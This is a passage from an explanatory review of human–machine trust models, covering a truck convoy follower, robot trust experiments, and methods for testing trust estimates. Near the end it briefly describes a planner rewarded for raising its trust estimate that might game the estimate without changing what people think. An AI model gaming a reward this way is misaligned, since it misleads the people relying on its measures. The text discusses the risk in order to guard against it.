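The result also depends on the assumption that people drive better when they trust the follower. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers may become less vigilant when they relax. If driving quality instead fell from 1 to 0.5 as the driver's trust rose from 0 to 1, the published gain of 0.5 would lead to a very different steady state, with the driver's trust at 0.97 and the follower's at only 0.52. The driver would be relaxed and inattentive, which would justify the follower keeping its distance. Alhaji and colleagues had this kind of negative link in mind.

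The model is not based on human data. Real drivers might notice only very large gaps, or might drive carefully whatever they think of the follower. The calculations show that a two-way model can produce lasting distrust, but they don't show how likely this is on a real road.

### Human data on one half of the loop

*The Architecture of Trust* (Alzahrani and Ahmad, 2025) reports a November 2025 experiment that tested a similar update rule on people. Its model covers only a person's trust in a robot, but it could serve as half of a two-way model. The results show that even this half is hard to get right.

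The model has three layers, taken from a framework by Hoff and Bashir. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, situational trust depends on the context, and learned trust comes from experience. The starting value is the average of the first two, which the researchers measured with questionnaires. After that:

next trust = trust + 0.25 × (experience − trust)

Each update closes a quarter of the difference between trust and experience, compared with a fifth in the truck model. If trust is 0.6 and experience is 0.9, for example, trust rises to 0.675. The experience score starts at 1, and the model makes two deductions:

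experience = 1 − average mismatch − ambiguity

The mismatch depends on the result, the risk, and whether the person follows or rejects the robot's advice. Ambiguity is the average difference between the number of failures the person expected and the number that occurred.

Twenty-five people played a card-matching game with a small humanoid robot called NAO in four sessions over two days. The robot suggested cards and was right about 80% of the time. Risk rose as players ran out of turns.

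The model's average trust score rose from 0.68 in the first session to 0.74 in the fourth. The players' own ratings barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.67. Alzahrani and Ahmad suggest that questionnaires may not be sensitive enough to detect small changes in trust. Another possibility is that trust didn't change and the model was wrong.

Across all the sessions, the correlation between the model's scores and the players' ratings was 0.231. Alzahrani and Ahmad call this strong, but the two measures share only about 5% of their variation. Even that may overstate how well the model predicts the ratings, because its starting values came partly from the same kind of questionnaire.

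The mismatch calculation may be part of the problem. Whenever a player follows the robot's advice, the mismatch is 0, even if the advice was wrong. When a player rejects wrong advice and gets a good result, the mismatch is 1 if the risk is low but 0 if it is high. The model can therefore count catching the robot's mistake as a good experience with the robot when the risk is high. Only the ambiguity term can penalize the mistake, and it measures surprise, so a failure the player expected is not penalized.

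In a two-way model, errors in estimating a person's trust would carry over into the other half of the model. If a robot wrongly estimated that a person's trust was rising, it might predict less supervision and change its behaviour, even though the person was watching as closely as before.

### How people respond to a machine's trust

In the truck model, the driver reacts to the gap and doesn't need to know why it has changed. People might also react to knowing that a machine trusts or distrusts them. Trust between people often depends on reciprocity, because someone who never trusts others can't expect much trust in return. Zonca and Sciutti (2021) argue in *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* that reciprocity may also matter between people and robots.

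Their main evidence is an experiment they ran with a colleague, Folsø, using the humanoid robot iCub. A participant and the robot each made judgements about what they perceived and showed how much they trusted the other. The robot's judgements were extremely accurate. The researchers varied how much trust the robot showed in the participant, who could see both its answers and its trust.

People did not learn from a robot that showed high trust in them, even though its answers were excellent. If they had simply reciprocated its trust, they would have relied on it more. Zonca and Sciutti explain that the robot's trust made it look incompetent. A participant who knows their own answers are only fair may doubt the judgement of a partner who relies on them.

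But participants were unwilling to show the robot that they distrusted it if they expected to work with it again. Reciprocity therefore affected the trust they expressed more than their actual opinion of the robot. Zonca and Sciutti report the direction of these effects but not their size.

Politeness is a problem for a model that links a person's trust in a robot to the robot's trust in that person. Suppose the robot shows more trust in the person, the person politely returns it, and the robot records a rise in human trust. The robot might then predict that the person will follow its advice in an emergency, even though the person privately thinks less of it than before. The robot would do better to check whether the person uses its answers.

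Other research gives weaker support for reciprocity. Zonca and Sciutti cite studies in which people reciprocated a robot's behaviour in economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In another study, people in a group were more willing to admit vulnerability after a robot had shown it. People were also more inclined to trust a robot that blamed itself for a shared failure. No robot in these studies explicitly told people how far it trusted them, so the effects could come from the robot's politeness or cooperation.

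In the rescue experiment by Centeio Jorge's team, the robot reported its trust in people, and explaining changes in that trust increased people's trust in the robot. But its reports were mostly favourable, and the explanations may have mattered more than the robot's trust itself.

The opposing view is that people's trust in machines doesn't need reciprocity. Zonca and Sciutti describe this as the unspoken assumption of most research in the field. In this view, the relationship is unequal, and people trust a machine if it works and stop trusting it if it fails. Zonca and Sciutti accept that a robot's performance is the main influence on trust. The pasteurisation plant experiment that Lee and See describe also supports this view, because participants' sense of how trustworthy they themselves appeared did not affect how much they delegated to automation.

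These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because reciprocity may appear only when a machine visibly evaluates people. The plant's controller gave no sign of judging anyone, whereas iCub has a face and expressed an opinion of its partner. Zonca and Sciutti add that people may also need to believe that a robot understands social norms, and most people know little about why robots act as they do.

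Designers also have to decide whether a robot should return distrust. Zonca and Sciutti suggest that this could be useful in care work. If a patient refused to trust a robot that could help them out of bed, the robot could show distrust in return, to signal that the patient had broken a social norm. Zonca and Sciutti are more worried about robots returning trust, since a robot that gave patients more freedom because they trusted it could endanger them.

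A robot has little reason to return a person's distrust when that distrust is justified. A patient whom the robot has nearly dropped should distrust it, and this distrust is not evidence that the patient is unreliable. If the robot lowered its artificial trust in response, the value would no longer estimate how far it could rely on the patient. Lowering it could also create the kind of trap that the truck equations produce with a high gain, in which each side's distrust sustains the other's.

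An experiment with the convoy could separate the effect of the gap from the effect of being distrusted. The follower would drop back by the same distance for every driver, but only some drivers would see a message giving their driving as the reason. If the message made no difference, designers could leave reciprocity out of the model; otherwise, the model would need to include the follower's messages as well as the gap. The researchers should record how often drivers check their mirrors as well as asking them about trust, because people may hide their distrust from a machine they expect to work with again.

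## Checking whether a model works

Nobody has yet compared the truck convoy equations with real drivers, and many other models of trust have not been tested on people either. In a 2026 review of 101 papers published from 2013 to 2023, Vinanzi and colleagues tallied where researchers had tested their models.

| Where researchers tested the model | Papers |
|---|---|
| Computer simulation only | 55 |
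| Physical robots | 30 |
| Online or screen-based studies with people | 8 |
| A mixture of these | 8 |

Some of the simulations put a virtual robot in a three-dimensional world. Others only fed different numbers into a formula and recorded the resulting trust score. Most of the mixed papers began in simulation and then moved to a physical robot.

About a quarter of the papers used trust-related measurements to judge the work, chiefly the model's own trust score. Judging a model by its own score is circular, because if the follower's score for the driver rises after every good stop, the software is following its formula, but the score could still be far too high. Most of the other papers measured task performance, usually by comparing the same robot with and without the trust model.

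The review found only two papers that compared their results with other published frameworks. That count looks slightly low, because the 101 papers also include Guo and Yang's comparison of the Beta model with two older ones, but such comparisons are rare. In 2020, Rezaei Khavas and colleagues complained that each trust model belonged to its own domain, so nobody could compare the models or judge their accuracy on a common scale. Vinanzi's team still found no agreement on how to measure success.

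These counts probably make the field look better tested than it is, because the review only included papers that had both a mathematical model of trust and an experiment that tested it. The team searched three databases for English-language papers that mentioned trust, humans, a robot or agent, and a model or architecture. They found 1,916 results, or 1,429 after removing duplicates, reviews and early-access papers. They cut the list to 438 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 101 by reading more closely.

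The team also left out models fitted to ratings from a user study, unless a second study tested them. The review doesn't cover research on explainable AI, research on what makes systems trustworthy, or anything published after 2023, so it is a poor guide to how researchers test trust in recent language models.

### Predicting people the model has not seen

A model of human trust should be able to predict the trust of people whose data was not used to train it. Many tests don't check this. A researcher with 20 trust ratings from each of 30 drivers might train a model on 480 ratings chosen at random and test it on the other 120. Nearly every driver would appear in both sets, so the model could do well just by learning which drivers are usually wary. The researcher could test the model better by training it on all the ratings from 24 drivers, predicting the ratings of the other six, and repeating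 this with different groups of six until every driver has been tested.

The difference matters most when people vary more from one another than they do from hour to hour. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people supervised a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. They rated their trust every 45 seconds during four sessions on different days, which gave 2,304 ratings. The model used their clicks, background questionnaires, and sensor readings from the heart, lungs, skin, eyes and brain. The researchers trained it on five of the six trials in each session and tested it on the remaining one.

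They measured its success with a statistic called Q²:

Q² = 1 − (model's total squared error ÷ total squared error of always guessing the average rating)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average. The model scored 0.64, with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always guessing the average would have given an error of about 0.21.

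But Q² can be high even if a model never predicts a change in trust. If half of the participants always gave 0.3 and the other half always gave 0.9, a model that recognised each person would score a perfect 1. Rindfuss's model could recognise people, because age and questionnaire answers are almost enough to identify someone in a group of 12. The researchers acknowledge that its predictions get worse when they leave out all of a person's data, but they don't give a figure.

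Prediction for new people is possible, however. Kintz, Clark and Anderson left out one whole participant at a time and reached a Q² of 0.58 for trust, using bodily signals and no personal information about the operator. The 0.64 and 0.58 results come from different experiments, so the gap between them does not measure how much harder new people are to predict.

To measure how much a model's accuracy for a person depends on having trained on that person's data, researchers need to test two versions of the model on the same data, one trained with the person and one without. *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information* (2026) did this for a model that predicts where people will walk. Leaving out each of nine people in turn raised the typical error from 0.61 to 0.64 metres, or 4.9%. Researchers could test trust models the same way.

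Sensor data can also leak between training and testing within a single recording. *TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) studied 31 people during two rides in a simulated self-driving car. Each person rated their trust 17 times on a scale from 1 to 10, while a wearable sensor and a camera recorded heart rate, gaze and facial expression. The best model predicted the rating correctly 94% of the time.

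To train it, the researchers filled in the trust values between ratings and cut the recordings into ten-second windows, with a new window starting every tenth of a second. This turned 527 ratings into roughly 400,000 examples, each covering almost the same ten seconds as its neighbours. They split the examples into five groups for testing, but don't describe keeping each person's data, or even neighbouring windows, in the same group. If near-identical windows ended up in both training and testing, the model could have scored 94% by matching each test window to its neighbour in the training data. The simple linear models, which are much worse at memorising examples, were right at most 26% of the time. That fits this explanation, but it could also mean that the link between bodily signals and trust is complicated.

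### Comparing the model with the last rating

Trust usually changes little from one moment to the next. In the models Williams and colleagues fitted, between 97% and 100% of a person's trust carries over at each step. A forecast that repeats the person's last rating will therefore often be close, and a trust model is useful only if it does better. Neither Williams's team nor Rindfuss's compared their models with such a forecast, and the Beta model's experiment also lacked this comparison.

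The table shows how a model can have a low average error and still add nothing. The driver starts with a trust rating of 0.80, and the follower stops late on the fourth trip.

| Trip | Driver's rating | Last rating | Error of last rating | Model's forecast | Error of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
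| 4, late stop | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.05 | | 0.05 |

An average error of 0.05 sounds impressive, but repeating the last rating does just as well. The model's improvement is zero:

improvement = 1 − (model's average error ÷ average error of the last rating)

The average error also doesn't show the model's worst failure. Its prediction barely changed after the late stop, when the follower most needed to know that the driver's trust had dropped. A model that was wrong by 0.05 on every trip would have the same average error but would have predicted the drop. Researchers should therefore report errors separately for the moments when trust changes sharply. Rindfuss's model did worse for participants whose trust swung sharply than for those whose trust was steady.

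The model has to be compared with the last rating the machine would really have. If drivers rate their trust only once a week, that rating may be six days old, and a model that updates during every trip has a much better chance of beating it than of beating a recent one. For a new driver with no ratings, the obvious baseline is the average rating of previous drivers.

A model that needs sensors should also beat one that uses only information the machine already has. *PPTP* (2025) compares the two for people working with a robot. A model using only how well the person and robot had done the task predicted people's trust level correctly 73.1% of the time. Adding signals from the muscles, skin and heart raised this to 81.1%. A factory would have to weigh that gain against the trouble of fitting its workers with sensors.

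### Predicting behaviour and improving outcomes

Ratings and behaviour can differ, so a model meant to predict overrides should be tested on overrides. Simple accuracy is misleading because overrides are rare. If a driver takes over on 5 of 100 trips, a model that never predicts a takeover is right 95% of the time. Researchers should report how many of the five takeovers the model predicted and how many false alarms it gave. They should also compare the model with a forecast based only on how often the driver has taken over before.

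A model that predicts trust accurately may still not help anyone. To test whether it helps, researchers need to let a machine act on the model's trust estimates and measure results such as accidents, delays, workload and unnecessary takeovers. A rise in the person's trust is not enough to show that the model helps, because people may come to trust a machine more than its reliability justifies.

The usual comparison between a robot with a trust model and one without it leaves a gap, because the two robots often differ in other ways. A robot that tracks trust may also move more cautiously, and people may benefit from the caution alone. An experiment with the convoy could divide drivers into three groups:

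- the follower uses its estimate of this driver's trust;
- the follower uses estimates it made earlier for a different driver;
- the follower ignores trust.

If the first two groups do equally well and both beat the third, the benefit comes from how the follower behaves in general, so it doesn't need to estimate each driver's trust.

### Scoring artificial trust

Artificial trust is easier to check in one respect, because it is often clear whether a person succeeded at a task. The machine records its forecast before the person starts and compares it with the result. The order matters because 17 of the 40 reviewed studies in which a robot trusts a person calculate trust from the person's performance, so a fair test has to use tasks that come after those used to calculate the score.

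The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is a standard way to compare probabilities with results. It counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0:

Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Always forecasting 0.5 gives 0.25. Here are five forecasts that the follower might make about a driver:

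| Task | Forecast of success | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet bend | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Joining a motorway | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Reversing into a loading bay | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Unlit road at night | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Narrow junction | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.94, so the Brier score is 0.94 ÷ 5 = 0.19. The driver succeeded at three of the five tasks, and forecasting 0.6 every time would have scored 0.24. The follower's forecasts therefore contain some information about which tasks the driver can do, although five tasks are far too few to be sure.

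Squaring the errors gives the true probability the lowest average score. Suppose a driver has a 70% chance of success. A forecast of 0.7 gives an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a forecast of 1 gives 0.30. Without squaring, the average error would be 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so a designer who minimised it would end up with an overconfident machine. This matters for the capability model, which can give a trust of 1 after a single success.

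The Brier score treats wrongful trust and wrongful distrust alike. A forecast of 0.9 before a failure and a forecast of 0.1 before a success both add 0.81. But the first may lead to an accident, while the second may cost a capable person their work. Testers should therefore report two further figures, which depend on the level of trust the machine requires before it hands over a task:

wrongful trust = failed tasks for which the machine trusted the person ÷ all failed tasks

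wrongful distrust = successful tasks for which the machine distrusted the person ÷ all successful tasks

If the follower requires a trust of 0.5, it wrongly trusted the driver in one of the two cases where the driver failed (the loading bay) and wrongly distrusted the driver in one of the three where the driver succeeded (the unlit road). Raising the required level to 0.75 would remove the wrongful trust without adding any wrongful distrust in these five cases, but with more data, a higher level would normally add some. Vinanzi and colleagues also recommend fairness audits and tests on a varied group of people.

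### Results that nobody sees

The follower could calculate its wrongful distrust on the unlit road only because the driver drove there anyway. In real use, a machine that distrusts someone usually doesn't let them do the task, so it gets no result to check its distrust against, as in the earlier table-setting example.

Suppose the follower's software divides 100 manoeuvres between itself and the driver. It gives the driver the 60 for which its trust in them is 0.9 and keeps the 40 for which its trust is 0.3. The driver is much better at those 40 than a trust of 0.3 implies.

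| Forecast | Who does the task | Tasks | Driver's successes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Driver | 60 | 54 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | Software | 40 | 32, if the driver had tried | 0.41, if anyone could calculate it |

The software's records contain only the first row, so its Brier score appears to be 0.09, while the score for all 100 tasks would be 0.22. Its rate of wrongful distrust is 32 out of 86, or 37%, but the records show no cases of it. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

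The most direct remedy is to give the person some of these tasks at random. If the software hands over a tenth of the 40, the driver gets four of them, and the tester counts each result ten times when estimating the overall rates. After 1,000 manoeuvres, the tester would have 40 such results. If the driver succeeded at 32, the true success rate would probably lie between about 65% and 90%, enough to show that a trust of 0.3 is far too low.

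This is risky when the distrust is justified. If the driver succeeds only 30% of the time, about 70% of the tasks handed over will fail. Handing over only low-risk tasks limits the damage, but success on an empty road is weak evidence of success on a crowded one. Designers can also let the person try while the machine is ready to take over, but whenever it does, they can't observe whether the person would have succeeded. A driving simulator avoids both problems, but people may drive differently in it.

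Random tests are harder to justify when a machine flags users for possible bad intentions. In the earlier example of a service that flags 67 of its users, approving a random tenth of them would let in about two who intend harm. The service could instead give flagged users a limited version of what they asked for, or have a person investigate a random sample of refusals.

Estimates of human trust can have the same gap. If a robot never reaches for the wine glass because it expects the person to step in, it gets no evidence about whether they would have let it continue.

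### From simulation to real use

A simulated person behaves as the designer assumed, so a simulation can reveal errors in a model's software but not in those assumptions. Vinanzi and colleagues add that performance often falls when researchers move a system from simulation to a physical robot. Most of the experiments with physical robots took place in laboratories, but Hsieh and colleagues collected trust data from people riding in a Tesla on a real road.

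Researchers have relied most on simulation for the machines that could do the most damage. Of the 12 papers about people's trust in aerial robots, 10 relied mainly on simulation, as did 5 of the 7 about autonomous vehicles. Researchers ran many more physical experiments with industrial robot arms, which are easier to test safely. None of the 101 papers describes an autonomous vehicle that estimates how far it can trust a person, so they offer no tested precedent for the convoy follower's assessment of its driver.

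Researchers can also use simulation to decide which methods to test with people. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive alongside a simulated self-driving car as it merged. They encountered three versions of the car's software, 20 times each. The researchers left out a rival method because it had performed as well as one of the three in simulation. Real drivers may respond differently to two methods even when simulated drivers respond to both in the same way, so the researchers should have tested the rival method with people too.

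Laboratory results from real people may not transfer either. In the *PPTP* experiment, trust and mental workload were both highest when the task was hardest, so a model trained on the participants' bodily signals may have learned to detect effort rather than trust. If a factory worker had to try harder because a robot kept failing, the model's trust estimate could rise while the worker's trust fell.

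Before a model controls anything, a company can run it silently during real work, with the follower recording its forecasts but not acting on them. Testers would compare the forecasts with the drivers' ratings and behaviour, and with the simple alternatives. They should fix the model and the pass mark beforehand, because the test is no longer independent if they keep adjusting the model to the new data. The company would also need a limited trial in which the follower acts on its estimates, because a silent trial cannot show how drivers will react to that.

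### When people know they are being scored

People may change their behaviour once a score affects their work. Suppose half of all drivers check their mirrors often and succeed at 95% of manoeuvres, while the others check rarely and succeed at 80%. Software that forecasts success from mirror checks has a Brier score of 0.104, slightly better than the 0.109 it would get by forecasting the 87.5% average for everyone.

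Then the drivers learn what raises their score, and all of them start to check their mirrors often. If frequent checking was only a sign of a careful driver, the success rate stays at 87.5%, but the software now forecasts 95% for everyone. Its Brier score worsens to 0.115, so forecasting the average for everyone would be more accurate. Testing the software before the drivers knew about the score would not have revealed this.

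The change isn't always a problem. If checking mirrors makes people drive better, the success rate will rise along with the score. Testers can distinguish the two cases by telling only some drivers how the score works, offering those drivers a reward for a high score, and checking whether the forecasts still match the results. Scoring the result itself, such as braking in time, also helps because it is harder to fake than a sign of care.

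Vinanzi and colleagues argue that people should know when a robot is monitoring and evaluating them, and should be able to contest its assessment, although keeping the score secret would make it harder to game. For example, a driver who knows that a late stop counts against them can point out that a pedestrian caused it. Vinanzi and colleagues also suggest involving users in deciding which errors should count.

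If designers reward a planner for raising its estimate of a person's trust, it may find actions that raise the estimate without changing what the person thinks. Designers should therefore keep at least one measure, such as an occasional questionnaire, out of the reward and use it only to check the estimate.

### Shared data

Most researchers collect their own data and choose their own comparisons, so it is hard to tell whether one model is better than another or just had an easier test. Public datasets would help. The TRUCE-AV recordings are available to anyone, and Bhalla and colleagues list three earlier public datasets on trust or comfort in self-driving cars, only one of which measured trust. Other researchers could now repeat the 94% test using people whose data was left out of training.

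The dataset has limits as a benchmark. Most of its trust ratings are high, so a model could do well on it and still be bad at detecting distrust. Its participants never had to decide whether to take over from the car, so the dataset can test predictions of ratings but not of overrides. A benchmark would also need a fixed group of test participants whose ratings the organisers keep private, so that researchers can't adjust their models to fit those ratings.

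Vinanzi and colleagues call for common benchmarks and for researchers to share their data, code and evaluation methods. A useful dataset for artificial trust would record many people attempting the same range of tasks, including those that a machine would have refused to give them. Ordinary work records would not be enough, because they leave out the tasks that people never got to try.
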